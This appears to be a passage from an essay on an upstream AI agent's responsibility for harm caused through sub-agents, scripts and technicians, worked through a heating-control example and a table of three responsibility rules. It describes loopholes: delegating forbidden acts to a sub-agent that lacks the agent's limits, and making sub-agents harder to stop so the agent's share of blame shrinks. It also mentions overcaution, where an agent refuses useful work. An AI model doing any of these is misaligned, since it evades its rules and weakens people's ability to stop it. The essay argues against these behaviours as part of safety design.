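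The 2025 text also ranks messages by source. Tool output has no authority by default, so if a sub-agent's report arrives as tool output, the upstream agent should treat it as information, not as an order. The surrounding software, not the model, labels each message. If the upstream agent's brief is labeled as a user's message, the sub-agent should normally follow it, but the brief cannot override the highest-ranking rules. This ranking protects people only if the sub-agent's developer trained it on those rules. A script isn't trained, so any limits on what it does must be written into its code.

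### Whether the discount should cover sub-agents

If Claude started the sub-agent in variant B, it might treat the sub-agent's choice as a third party's free action and hold itself to the lower standard. The locksmith example suggests that Claude should not, because the sub-agent, unlike the lockpicking student, is not an independent wrongdoer. The moral case for treating enablers more leniently mostly fails here for the same reason.

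Counting harm as less serious when it passes through sub-agents would also create a loophole much like Armstrong's. Suppose an agent must not set the heating below 5°C. It could start a sub-agent without that limit and have it lower the heating further, and its own rules would penalize it less than if it had done so directly.

The upstream agent can reasonably account for its uncertainty about what the sub-agent will do, but the probability of harm already includes that uncertainty. Suppose the sub-agent has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of damage, and a safeguard that costs $7,000 would prevent it. The expected damage is $10,000, so the agent should add the safeguard. If it halved that figure because the sub-agent makes the final choice, it would count only $5,000 and wrongly leave the safeguard out, even though the expected damage would still be $10,000.

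Some agents do resemble third parties. If the upstream agent negotiates with an energy supplier's agent, the supplier's agent has its own instructions and someone else is responsible for it. An intruder who takes over a sub-agent also introduces a new aim. In variant C, the technician is a person who has a job and can choose how to act, so the discount more plausibly applies.

### Three rules for the upstream agent

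A developer that rejects the discount still has to decide how far the agent's responsibility should reach. The table applies three possible rules to the heating case.

| Rule | Variant A: the script alone | Variant B: the sub-agent | Variant C: the technician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the intermediary's acts as your own | As if the agent had cut the heating itself | As if the agent had chosen the low setting itself | As if the agent had installed the script in the second building |
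| Answer only for foreseeable acts | Covered, because frost in winter is foreseeable | Covered if a vague brief makes a dangerous setting likely | Covered if others were likely to copy the script |
| Answer in proportion to control | Almost fully | Less than fully, because the sub-agent chose the setting | Only slightly, because the technician chose the building |

The simplest rule is to treat an intermediary's acts as the agent's own, so that the agent can't avoid responsibility by delegating. But this would make the agent responsible for things it could not have predicted, such as a sub-agent's strange reaction to a misprint in a heating bill. The agent might then refuse useful work or do everything itself. It would also have a reason to keep watching and controlling whatever it had made after the task was over, even though it should accept being turned off.

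The foreseeability rule avoids this, because an agent can finish its work once it has dealt with the likely dangers. But an agent may foresee little because it hardly looks, so the rule should cover any danger the agent would mention if asked what might go wrong. Some harms will still surprise everyone, and outcome penalties in training are better suited to those.

Making an agent answer for harms in proportion to its control rewards it for giving control away, whereas treating every act as its own has the opposite effect. An upstream agent could reduce its share of responsibility by making its sub-agents harder to stop. The developer can prevent this by measuring control at the time of the handoff. In variant B, the upstream agent could have cut the chance of a burst from 0.50 to 0.03 by including a minimum, so it controlled most of the risk even though it did not choose the setting. In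 variant C, it controlled what the script contained but not where the technician used it.

Foreseeability seems the best general rule for an agent's ordinary work, but a stricter rule is better for firm prohibitions. An agent that must not do something itself should not knowingly arrange for a script, a sub-agent or a trained model to do it. Shutdown should also extend to whatever the agent makes, whether or not the agent foresees a need for it, because people use shutdown largely for problems that nobody foresaw.

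Under these rules, the upstream agent in variant B would have put a minimum temperature in the script, blocked the sub-agent from removing it, passed on the weather forecast, and given the firm's staff a way to stop both agents and return the heating to a safe setting. If the sub-agent ran on another company's model, the upstream agent could not assume it followed the same rules, so the limit in the controller would matter more than anything in the brief.
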